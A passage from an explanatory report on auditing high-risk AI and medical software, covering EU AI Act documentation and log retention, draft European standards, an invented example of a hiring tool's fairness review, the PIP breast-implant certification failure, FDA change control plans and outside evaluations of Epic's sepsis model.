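The dated and signed test reports are the most useful part for an outsider because they show who vouched for a result and whether the test came before or after the provider chose its limit. Other entries are weaker evidence. For example, a provider could describe its quarterly risk reviews accurately and in detail without recording what any of them changed.

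A provider must keep the file up to date, but in doing so it can erase the record of its earlier limits. For example, if it raises its limit on wrongful rejections from 2% to 4% and edits the file, the old limit disappears. Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes to the system but doesn't expressly mention changes to the limits the provider uses to judge it. A careful provider therefore keeps every superseded version of the file.

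Small and medium-sized companies may supply the Annex IV information in a simplified form. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would extend this option to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. Shorter files take less work to write, but an investigator needs the test results and dates just as much from a small provider.

### Logs, and how long anyone keeps them

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people spot situations in which the system may present a risk or have undergone a substantial modification. They must also support post-market monitoring and the deployer's monitoring of how the system operates. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person's face in a crowd. For that use, the logs must record when each use began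 and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

The provider decides what the ranking program logs. A minimal entry might record that the program ranked 60 applications at 14:05 on 3 March. A more useful entry would add the program's version, each application's score, and whether a recruiter later opened that application. From the record of opened applications, the provider could have noticed that the warehouse's recruiters had stopped reading rejected ones.

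Even a detailed log will not show unequal treatment unless someone can link it to the applicants' sex, age or other characteristics. Applications often include sex and age but rarely ethnicity or health, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The AI Act makes a limited exception for detecting and correcting bias.

A standard on logging should eventually reduce the provider's discretion. The current draft, prEN 18229-1, also covers transparency and human oversight. ("EN" marks a European standard and "pr" a draft.) The draft standard on risk management lists prEN 18229-1 as a normative reference, which means that following the risk management standard requires following some or all of the logging standard. A company will therefore not be able to follow the risk management standard in full until the logging standard is ready.

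Articles 18, 19 and 26(6) set very different retention periods for documents and logs.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including the monitoring plan | Provider | Until 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Quality management documentation | Provider | Same |
| Declaration of conformity, and any decisions by a notified body | Provider | Same |
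| Logs under the provider's control | Provider | Six months |
| Logs under the deployer's control | Deployer | Six months |

Suppose the program rejects an applicant in January, and she complains to the authority in September. The provider must still have its signed test report from before the sale. But the January logs may have been deleted in July, and without them nobody can reconstruct how the program processed her application and the others from that month.

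The Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs and requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose. A hiring tool arguably needs a longer period, because discrimination often takes time to discover. But logs about job applicants are personal data, and under data protection law a company should not keep them longer than necessary. A sensible compromise is to store the quarterly totals for each group and version for the full ten years, since totals this large identify nobody, and to preserve the underlying logs whenever a review finds something wrong. With only the totals, an outsider can check the arithmetic but not whether the provider counted the right people.

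Each company's logging duty covers only the logs it controls, and the provider may hold none if the warehouse operator runs the program on its own servers. A provider that needs regular figures from its customers should require them in the sales contract.

### The post-market monitoring plan

Under Article 72, the provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether the system still complies. This wording makes it hard for a provider to rely on complaints alone. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the effort must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

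The provider must base this work on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The 2024 text required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), replaced the template with guidance, which the Commission must issue by 2 September 2027. Providers of hiring systems will then have three months before their duties begin.

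A common template would have let an authority compare the plans of two hiring companies line by line. Guidance gives providers more freedom to fit the plan to the system, but also to write a plan that commits them to very little. An investigator would learn nothing from "We will monitor fairness regularly." A usable plan for the ranking program would state which figure the provider calculates, from whose data, how often and for how many applicants. It would also state who receives the result and what that person must do if it is bad.

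### EN 18286: the standard for quality management

The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act. EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, was the first to be ready. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the two organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission decision that cites it. Its reach is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests in announcing that the standard "changes everything".

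The standard targets Article 17, which requires providers to have written policies, procedures and responsibilities for meeting their duties. The provider must write down which tests it will perform before, during and after development, and how often, whereas Article 9 does not require it to set an interval for repeated testing. Article 17 also requires procedures for keeping records and a framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, covers change management in the same chapter as legal compliance and conformity assessment. This grouping makes sense because a provider that misjudges a change may skip an assessment that the law requires.

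*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, by three employees of the certification company BSI (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), explains that the standard has clauses on technical documentation, post-market monitoring and serious incident reporting because a provider needs procedures for all of these. Most of the requirements for the AI system itself are left to separate standards, all of which were still drafts when the three spoke in July 2026.

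| Subject | Article of the Act | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Data governance | 10 | prEN 18284 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |

Naderi and colleagues state that EN 18286 is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for conformity assessment. A company could therefore hold a certificate for EN 18286 and still have set a careless limit for its ranking program. The slides are less reliable where they advertise BSI's own testing service, as in the claim on one slide that every provider or deployer of high-risk AI will need a third-party conformity assessment. That claim is wrong for hiring systems and for most other uses in Annex III.

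Following a harmonised standard gives a provider a legal presumption of compliance. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits this presumption to the requirements that the cited standard covers, which it describes as those in Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is outside that range, so it is unclear how strong a presumption a standard for Article 17 can give. The Commission clearly wanted such a standard, and an authority would probably look favourably on a company that follows it. There is less doubt about Article 9. Until the Official Journal cites a risk management standard, the provider has to show with its own arguments and evidence that its risk management complies.

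EN 18286 improves on older certificates by requiring separate evidence for each AI system. Many companies already follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Naderi and colleagues point out that it covers whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, whereas EN 18286 covers whether the provider's quality system keeps each AI system compliant. A provider can still share general procedures among its products, but an auditor who wants the test results for the ranking program should not have to accept a company-wide fairness policy instead.

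### prEN 18228: the draft standard for risk management

The standard for Article 9 is further behind and is still a draft. BSI's *BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management* (2026) lists it as published for comment on 7 May 2026. At this stage, which CEN calls the enquiry, national standards bodies comment and the wording can still change. The draft's cover carries a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard.

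CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft sent out for enquiry, follows the product safety tradition. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, as Guide 51 does, and excludes risks to the organisation from its scope. The harms include interference with fundamental rights, and an annex covers how to set limits for them. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) also notes that the draft expressly considers the needs of vulnerable people.

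The draft starts with the criteria for acceptable risk, for which management sets a policy. The provider then needs one process for the criteria on individual residual risks and another for the criterion on the overall residual risk. A system can meet every individual criterion and still fail the overall one. Suppose the provider of the ranking program allowed each cause of error to lead to the wrongful rejection of at most 2% of qualified applicants. If the program wrongly rejected 1.9% because of career gaps, another 1.9% because of foreign degrees and another 1.9% because of unusual job titles, each risk would pass, but the program would be turning away more than one qualified applicant in twenty.

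The provider has to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels", reasonably, since no single number could suit hiring programs, lifts and exam software alike. An annex on objective evidence for the criteria should help an outsider ask what evidence supports a limit. However, "objective" here means that someone can check whether the program meets the criterion, and a limit of 10% is as easy to check as a limit of 2%.

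The risk management plan for the ranking program would assign tasks and dates. The risk management file is the set of records and other documents that risk management produces, a term the draft takes from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. After analysing and evaluating the risks, the provider tests the system according to a test plan, which describes the objectives of the tests and the means and schedule for achieving them. The test plan belongs in the file, so an investigator should be able to compare the tests the provider planned with those it ran. If the test plan lists five groups of applicants and the report covers four, she can ask why one is missing.

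Further clauses cover the choice of risk control measures, whether the provider implemented them, whether they work, and what risk remains. A separate clause requires a review of the whole risk management process. The last clause divides the work before and after sale into collecting information, reviewing it and taking action. This division helps tell the two kinds of review apart, because a procedural review typically has extensive records of collecting and reviewing information but almost none of taking action.

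The draft defines a record as a document that states results achieved or provides evidence of activities performed. Minutes showing that the risk team met in March therefore count as a record, even if the team achieved nothing.

### "Independent experts" in the drafts

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces, contains a note that looks like a step towards independent evaluation. It lists activities that verification of work on risks to fundamental rights "can include", such as consultation with affected people, testing in real-world conditions, and review by a team of "independent experts" from several fields.

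The note does not oblige anyone to hire independent experts. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, and another note in the same draft explains that "can" marks a possibility. The provider could choose consultation instead, or another way to verify its work. The note also does not specify whom the experts must be independent from. The draft defines an audit as an independent process too, yet allows a company to conduct its own internal audit.

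Another reason not to rely on the note is that it may have changed since the October draft. That draft took its definition of verification from an early version of prEN 18228. In the May 2026 version of prEN 18228, the definition has three notes, and none of them mentions independent experts, affected people or human rights bodies. Naderi and colleagues refer to clauses 8.8 and 9.7 of EN 18286, which were not in the October draft, so the drafters also revised that standard after October. Anyone citing the note should therefore check it against the published standard. Even if the note is unchanged, a provider could follow the standard without using any independent experts.

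In keeping with ISO's neutrality principle, no clause heading in either draft mentions independence, although prEN 18228 has one on the competence of personnel.

### An invented example: two reviews of the same result

The people, dates and numbers in this example are invented. Testers can check the 2% limit on wrongful rejections in a laboratory, where they know which applicants are qualified. In actual use, nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. The provider therefore also uses the logs to monitor how often the program selects men and women for an interview. The selection rate of one group divided by that of the other must stay at 0.80 or above. Auditors in New York City calculate a similar ratio.

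In the first quarter of 2028, the program selects 400 of 2,000 men, or 20%, and 296 of 2,000 women, or 14.8%. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 14.8 ÷ 20 = 0.74. To reach 0.80, the program would have to select 320 women, 24 more than it did.

Chance affects any such figure. Statisticians usually calculate its margin of error on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is √(1/296 − 1/2,000 + 1/400 − 1/2,000), or about 0.070. Taking 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.85. The interval includes 0.80, so the provider cannot rule out that the program meets its limit and that this quarter's result was low by chance. If the true ratio were exactly 0.80, a result of 0.74 or lower would occur about one time in eight.

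The table shows what two different companies might write down after the same result.

| Date | Records of the procedural review | Records of the substantive review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The plan sets a threshold of 0.80 and a quarterly review. | The plan sets a threshold of 0.80 for the measured ratio, whatever the interval, with at least 1,000 applicants per group. Below it, the head of compliance must suspend the ranking. |
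| 3 April | The ratio is 0.74, with an interval of 0.65 to 0.85. | The same figures, with the program's version (2.4), the log extract and the code for the calculation. |
| 5 April | The development team notes that the interval includes 0.80. It lowers the threshold to 0.70 and accepts the risk. | The head of compliance suspends the ranking, and recruiters read all applications themselves. The lead developer objects in writing that the result may be chance. |
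| 20 April | No entry. | Version 2.4 had started to score weekly working hours, which marked down part-time work. On the same applications, version 2.3 gives a ratio of 0.88. |
| 15 May | No entry. | A tester from another department runs version 2.5, which ignores working hours, on new applications. It selects 600 of 3,000 men and 546 of 3,000 women. The ratio is 0.91, with an interval of 0.82 to 1.01. |
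| 18 May | No entry. The next review is in July. | The head of compliance ends the suspension and leaves the threshold at 0.80. Recruiters reread the applications that version 2.4 rejected. |

Nobody in the first company falsified anything. The team calculated the ratio correctly, reported the interval, signed the minutes on time, and made a statistical remark that is true. However, it used the uncertainty only in its own favour, although an interval of 0.65 to 0.85 gives no more reason to assume a ratio of 0.80 than one of 0.68. In July, the threshold of 0.70 will already be in place, so another ratio of 0.74 will pass without discussion.

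The lead developer in the second company makes the same point about chance, but the plan had already settled what to do about it. A more cautious rule would have the company act only when the whole interval lies below 0.80. With 2,000 applicants in each group, that rule would detect a true ratio of 0.74 in only about one review in five, while the rule in the plan would detect it in almost nine out of ten. If the selection rates stayed the same, the cautious rule would need roughly 6,200 applicants per group before it triggered action, so thousands more people would pass through a program the company already suspected.

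The stricter rule also has a drawback. A program with a true ratio of 0.90 would fall below 0.80 by chance in about one review in 28, causing a needless suspension about every seven years. That seems acceptable for a hiring tool, because recruiters can read applications themselves for a few weeks, but it might not be for a system that people need every hour. In either case, the company should weigh the two kinds of error before it sees a result.

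Lowering a threshold can be justified, and prEN 18228 has a section on establishing and updating the criteria. The provider might discover, for instance, that women had applied mainly for jobs with many more applicants per place, so that comparing all jobs together was misleading. It could then propose a separate comparison for each type of job. An outsider would want to see three things that the first company's record lacks: evidence for the new rule other than the bad result, the results under both the old and new rules, and approval from someone with no stake in keeping the program on sale.

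The retest needed both new data and another tester. The developers had found the cause in the first-quarter applications, so they could have adjusted version 2.5, even unintentionally, to do well on those applications in particular. They also expected their repair to work. A tester who starts from new applications and took no part in the repair is less likely to share that expectation. She is still only modestly independent, because she works for the same company.

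An authority would find it hard to prove that the first company broke the law, because neither Article 9 nor the draft standard sets an acceptable level of risk. Its best argument is that the company had a duty to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and designing the system to ignore working hours was feasible. But the authority would need to know that working hours were the cause, which the company never investigated. If the company's logs are gone after six months, the authority may not be able to identify the cause.

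### What an outsider must be able to reconstruct

An audit trail for the ranking program should let a stranger work out the following, without having to ask the people who wrote it:

- Versions: which version ran at which deployer on which dates, and what changed from the one before. Without this, nobody could have connected the ratio of 0.74 with the scoring of working hours.
- Data: which applications the reviewers counted, which they left out and why. Leaving out 200 women who later withdrew could move the ratio past the threshold. For a retest, the record should also state whether the developers had seen the data before.
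- Thresholds and their changes: the old value, the new value, the reason, and whether the person who proposed the change already knew the result.
- Results: all the tests, including those that failed or that the team repeated. A provider that tries ten versions of a calculation and files the best one has a tidy record and a worthless result.
- Dissent: who objected, on what grounds, and what answer they got. In the example, the objector was a developer who wanted to keep the program running. In other companies it may be a junior tester who wanted to stop it, and the minutes will record only that the meeting agreed.
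- Decisions: which options the decision-maker had, what information reached her and when, and what happened afterwards. "Risk accepted" should come with a reason that someone could dispute.
- Names and dates: who did each of these things, and in what order. Dates are the only way to show that a rule came before the result, and they prove it only if nobody can alter them later, which is the purpose of tamper-evident records.

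Annex IV covers versions, data, test reports, signatures and dates reasonably well. It does not expressly require a history of thresholds or a record of dissent, the entries that would embarrass a company most. A provider can add them through the record-keeping procedures that Article 17 requires, and most of them take only a few lines. An authority that receives a file without them can still ask for earlier versions of the monitoring plan and compare the dates of threshold changes with the dates of the test reports.

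## Medical AI: outside assessors, planned changes and a sepsis model

Medical device makers kept risk management files long before the AI Act, and European notified bodies have read such files since the 1990s. Examples from medicine include a certifier that overlooked a fraud for years, a US scheme for approving software changes in advance, and a hospital prediction model that outsiders have tested many times.

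### ISO 14971

The files follow ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Its first full edition appeared in 2000 and the current one in 2019. For each device, the manufacturer writes a plan with criteria for acceptable risk, goes through the usual risk management cycle, and weighs the overall residual risk against the device's medical benefits. It reviews whether it has carried out the plan before the device is sold, and must keep collecting information from production and use afterward.

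Suppose a company makes a program that warns nurses when a hospital patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program can miss a case, or it can give so many false alarms that nurses stop looking at them. A lower alarm threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms, so the company must weigh both risks together. If hospitals later report that nurses ignore the alarms, the company must reconsider whether the risk it accepted is still acceptable and decide what to do about the copies already in use.

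ISO 14971 requires the people who do this work to be competent, but not to be independent of the design team. It also lets the manufacturer set the acceptable level of risk, as the draft European standard for AI does. In the EU, the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 provides for outside scrutiny.

### What a notified body does after the first certificate

The regulation sorts devices into classes by risk. Manufacturers assess most class I devices themselves, but a notified body must assess devices in classes IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so the sepsis program would need assessment by a notified body. That requirement would also make it high-risk under the AI Act.

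A certificate lasts at most five years. During that time, Annex IX, which sets out the most common procedure, gives the notified body continuing work:

- Surveillance audits: at least once every 12 months, auditors check that the manufacturer applies its approved quality management system and its plan for monitoring devices after sale.
- Unannounced visits: at least once every five years, auditors arrive without warning at the manufacturer's site and, where appropriate, at its suppliers'. They test a sample of the devices or of the production process.
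- File sampling: for classes IIa and IIb, the notified body first reads the technical documentation of only some of the manufacturer's devices, and it reads more during later surveillance. For class III, it reads the file of every device.
- Review of changes: the manufacturer must report plans for substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. If the notified body has certified the design of a particular device, it must also approve changes that could affect that device's safety or performance.

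The AI Act sets no such minimum for its own periodic audits. Even with annual audits, a company that updates its sepsis program every month will have changed it a dozen times between audits, and the auditors depend on the company's own judgement about which changes to report. If the company sells ten similar programs, the auditors may not sample this one's file for years.

Surprise visits also work differently for software, because there is no production line to sample from. Auditors would learn more by checking whether hospitals are running the version in the file.

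### The PIP breast implants

The older European rules allowed unannounced visits but did not require them. The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, showed the weakness of this arrangement. Mezher (2017) reported in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the case heavily influenced the revision of the rules.

The facts are in a ruling by the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil cases. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and later renewed the approval three times. In March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into class III, TÜV also certified the design of PIP's silicone implants. The design file named a filling gel made by Nusil, but PIP had been using a different, unapproved gel since October 2002.

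TÜV carried out surveillance and certification audits between November 2004 and February 2009, and the certificates stayed in force. In March 2010, inspectors from the French agency for the safety of health products found the unapproved gel during a two-day inspection. The implants were at risk of rupturing early, and the gel irritated tissue. Health authorities in France and elsewhere advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. A victims' lawyer put the number of patients at 400,000 worldwide.

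The auditors inspected PIP's purchasing department, and some of them told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database, but it did not falsify the entries for Nusil gel. Those entries showed that it bought none in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 implants. The auditors did not act on the mismatch or ask Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

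The auditors also announced their visits. According to the court, PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed it.

According to *Prothèses PIP* in Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV has maintained that it could not have detected the fraud within the tasks the law gave it. It told the court that comparing gel purchases with implant production was complex, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel among PIP's many materials, work out how many implants of the relevant type the company had made, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. TÜV argued that this work made sense only if there was already reason for suspicion, and added that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' between 2002 and 2007. These are reasonable grounds for missing a small shortfall, but they hardly excuse missing a year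 without any gel purchases, which only a very large stock could have explained.

### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left compensation to national law.

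National courts had already disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, every German court that had ruled on PIP cases had rejected TÜV's liability, while a court in Toulon had accepted it in 2013. A French appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, but the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018.

In May 2023, the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties. It reasoned that the missing purchases were evidence of a possible fault, so the auditors should have made a surprise visit. The judges did not accept that a notified body could disregard records it had inspected. They annulled the ruling on damages because the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence had counted the harm from April 2001, before the fraud began. They sent that question to the appeal court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac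 (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, list two further rulings from 2024 on the certifier's liability.

In a second ruling on the same day, the Cour de cassation described how the auditors had noted large and repeated deviations in sterilisation and complaint handling, but played them down in their reports and recommended keeping the certificate. TÜV's French subsidiary, which supplied auditors, had also grown steadily closer to the manufacturer.

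TÜV was structurally separate from PIP and could have withdrawn its certificate, but this did not prevent the failure. PIP had chosen TÜV as its certifier and had been a TÜV client for more than twelve years. The rulings do not establish whether money, familiarity or inattention made the auditors lenient.

The 2017 regulation addresses several of these failures. It requires surprise visits, and it requires auditors of class III devices to check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material match the number of finished products. A lead auditor generally may not attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. The minimum for surprise visits is still low, at one every five years. PIP's fraud lasted almost seven and a half years, so this rule would have guaranteed only one surprise visit in that time.

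### Planned changes in the United States

PIP was supposed to keep using the same gel, so any difference from the file was a fault. Developers of medical AI, by contrast, often intend to change their products, and the reviewer has to decide which changes are acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can decide this in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It replaced a December 2024 version. According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), that version stayed close to the draft but covered AI in general, not just machine learning.

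A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a significant change to a device. Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that a manufacturer with an approved plan can make the changes described in the plan without a new authorisation. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should contain the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects.

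For the sepsis program, the description of changes might read: "We will retrain the program every six months on new patient records. The inputs will stay the same, and the program will still be for adults only." The description should also state whether every hospital gets the same new version or each gets its own.

The method would cover where the new records come from, how the company retrains the program, and how it tests the result. For instance, the company might set aside 20,000 hospital stays that it never uses for training. A new version would have to catch at least 70% of the sepsis cases among them, and at least one alarm in five would have to be correct. If a version failed, the company would record the failure and keep the old version.

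The assessment of effects would cover risks, such as alarms changing the data. If a nurse responds to an alarm so quickly that the patient never develops sepsis, the alarm looks false in the records. A program that learns from those records may stop warning about similar patients.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device application. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, companies can submit a plan through any of the FDA's three main routes to market, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application. The plan above does not cover extending the sepsis program to children, so the company would have to apply again if that change was significant.

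An early authorised example is Caption Guidance, software that shows medical staff how to move an ultrasound probe so that even nurses without specialist training can get a usable picture of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and, in its 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software, highlighted the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol for future changes, including the measures, acceptance criteria and methods for testing them.

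### What the FDA checks and what the developer decides

The FDA's review is independent where the developer's judgement matters most. Its staff can reject a plan because the changes are too broad, the test is unsuitable or the required result is too low, and they decide before anyone knows how the next version will perform. Under an approved plan, the hiring company that lowered its threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 after a bad quarter would have had to go back to the regulator first.

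The developer does everything else. It collects the new records, decides which patients had sepsis, runs the test, calculates the result, and judges whether a change falls within the plan. FDA inspectors can examine the records later, but no outsider has to see the result before the new version reaches patients. Even an honest developer can get an inflated result by testing many versions on the same 20,000 stays, so a good plan would limit how often the developer can reuse those stays.

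In the EU, a notified body would at least audit the same developer every year. But an assessor may learn less about a particular update from a yearly audit of procedures than from a precise test with a required result. Regulators could combine the two arrangements by requiring the developer to send each test result to an outside assessor, who would repeat a few of the tests on data the developer had never seen.

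Neither the plan nor the audit helps much if the developer has defined success badly. If the sepsis program counts a case only when the hospital bills for sepsis treatment, every new version can pass its test and still be of little use to nurses.

### The 2021 evaluation of Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for hospital records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

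Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63.

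At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity, the share of cases it caught, was 33%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case.

Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, when a higher one would have suited ordinary doctors and nurses better. It also said they had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Epic pointed to 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and whom the model had flagged.

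A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which already missed two-thirds of the cases, would have missed even more. The AUC would have stayed the same because it takes every threshold into account. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model, because some of them might have benefited from an alert. But to reach them, staff would have had to respond to alerts for 6,971 patients, or about 38 patients for each of the 183.

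In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave a different explanation for the gap. He said "Epic isn't wrong in their analysis" and explained that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of the US health authorities, and did not credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

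The timing matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the patient's score could rise, and the model would appear to have predicted what the doctor already thought. A later Michigan study removed this advantage by using only data from before patients had tests or treatment. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model then did no better than chance.

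### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3. Sepsis-3 requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, which researchers recognise from orders for cultures and antibiotics. Hospitals can also train the new version on their own patients' records.

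In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. It beat the first version at every site and still performed reasonably well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised the sepsis.

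False alarms remained a problem. When the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The required threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's setting could get a very different result.

Outside evaluators can also adopt a developer's assumptions. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's early scores were unreliable. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Counting those patients as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The exclusion is defensible, since nobody can give much warning of sepsis that develops within an hour, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs both figures.

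Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the model before deciding whether to use it. It trained the model on its own records, then ran it for almost six months without showing staff the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3 for 198,494 hospital visits. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases. It would have flagged 21% of all visits, and staff would have had to examine about nine flagged patients to find one case. Because staff did not see the scores, the model could not distort the results by changing what doctors did. This may have happened in the four-system study, where the model was already in use.

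Measured performance also depends on how researchers count predictions. Most studies use only each patient's highest score, but nurses see alerts one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, using the version of the model without local training. The AUC was 0.86 when counted by patient and 0.62 when counted by prediction, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24.

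### Separating the evaluator from the definition and the patients

The table gives results counted by patient. The 2025 figures come from a study by Currey and Tarabichi in the emergency department of a hospital serving many low-income patients. Dutta and colleagues summarise the study.

| Evaluator | Version | Definition of sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | First | Billing codes, dated from the clinician's action | 0.76–0.83 |
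| Michigan Medicine, 2021 | First | US surveillance and clinical criteria | 0.63 |
| Currey and Tarabichi, 2025 | First | Sepsis-3 | 0.77 |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | First | Sepsis-3 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Epic | Revised | Sepsis-3 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Currey and Tarabichi, 2025 | Revised | Sepsis-3 | 0.90 |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | Revised | Sepsis-3 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Revised | Sepsis-3 | 0.89 |
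| Tuttle and colleagues | Revised, no local training | Sepsis-3 | 0.86 |

The first two rows differ in the evaluator, the definition and the patients, so the gap between their results does not by itself show that the developer overstated the model's performance. Other comparisons show that the definition and the patients can account for large differences.

The Mass General Brigham study shows the effect of the sepsis definition most clearly, because it kept the model, patients and evaluators the same. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.85 under a definition used for public health surveillance, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.94 under one based on the rules for hospital quality reporting. They also cite other researchers' evaluation of the first version, which identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

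Differences between patients can have an even larger effect. Wong and colleagues used one definition throughout, yet the first version's AUC varied from 0.65 at one health system to 0.84 at another. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Michigan Medicine treats many seriously ill patients, which may partly explain its low figure in 2021.

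The revised model gives the best available comparison between evaluators, because Epic and the outsiders all used Sepsis-3. Their figures largely overlap, and some of the outsiders' are higher than Epic's, which suggests that Epic calculated its results correctly. The choice of evaluator could still matter, since the patients and the local training also varied. To test that, Epic and an outside team would have to evaluate the same version on the same patients without seeing each other's results.

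In 2021, the Michigan team asked whether the model warned clinicians early enough to help, whereas Epic had measured how well it predicted the cases that clinicians recognised. Someone who repeated Epic's calculation on Epic's data might have confirmed the result without noticing this difference. Technical and managerial independence includes the freedom to choose the definition and the timing, and that freedom mattered more here than rechecking the calculation.

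Sepsis-3 does not fully solve the problem because it counts only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. The results therefore still omit any case that every clinician missed, a limitation Wong and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether the evaluations changed anything

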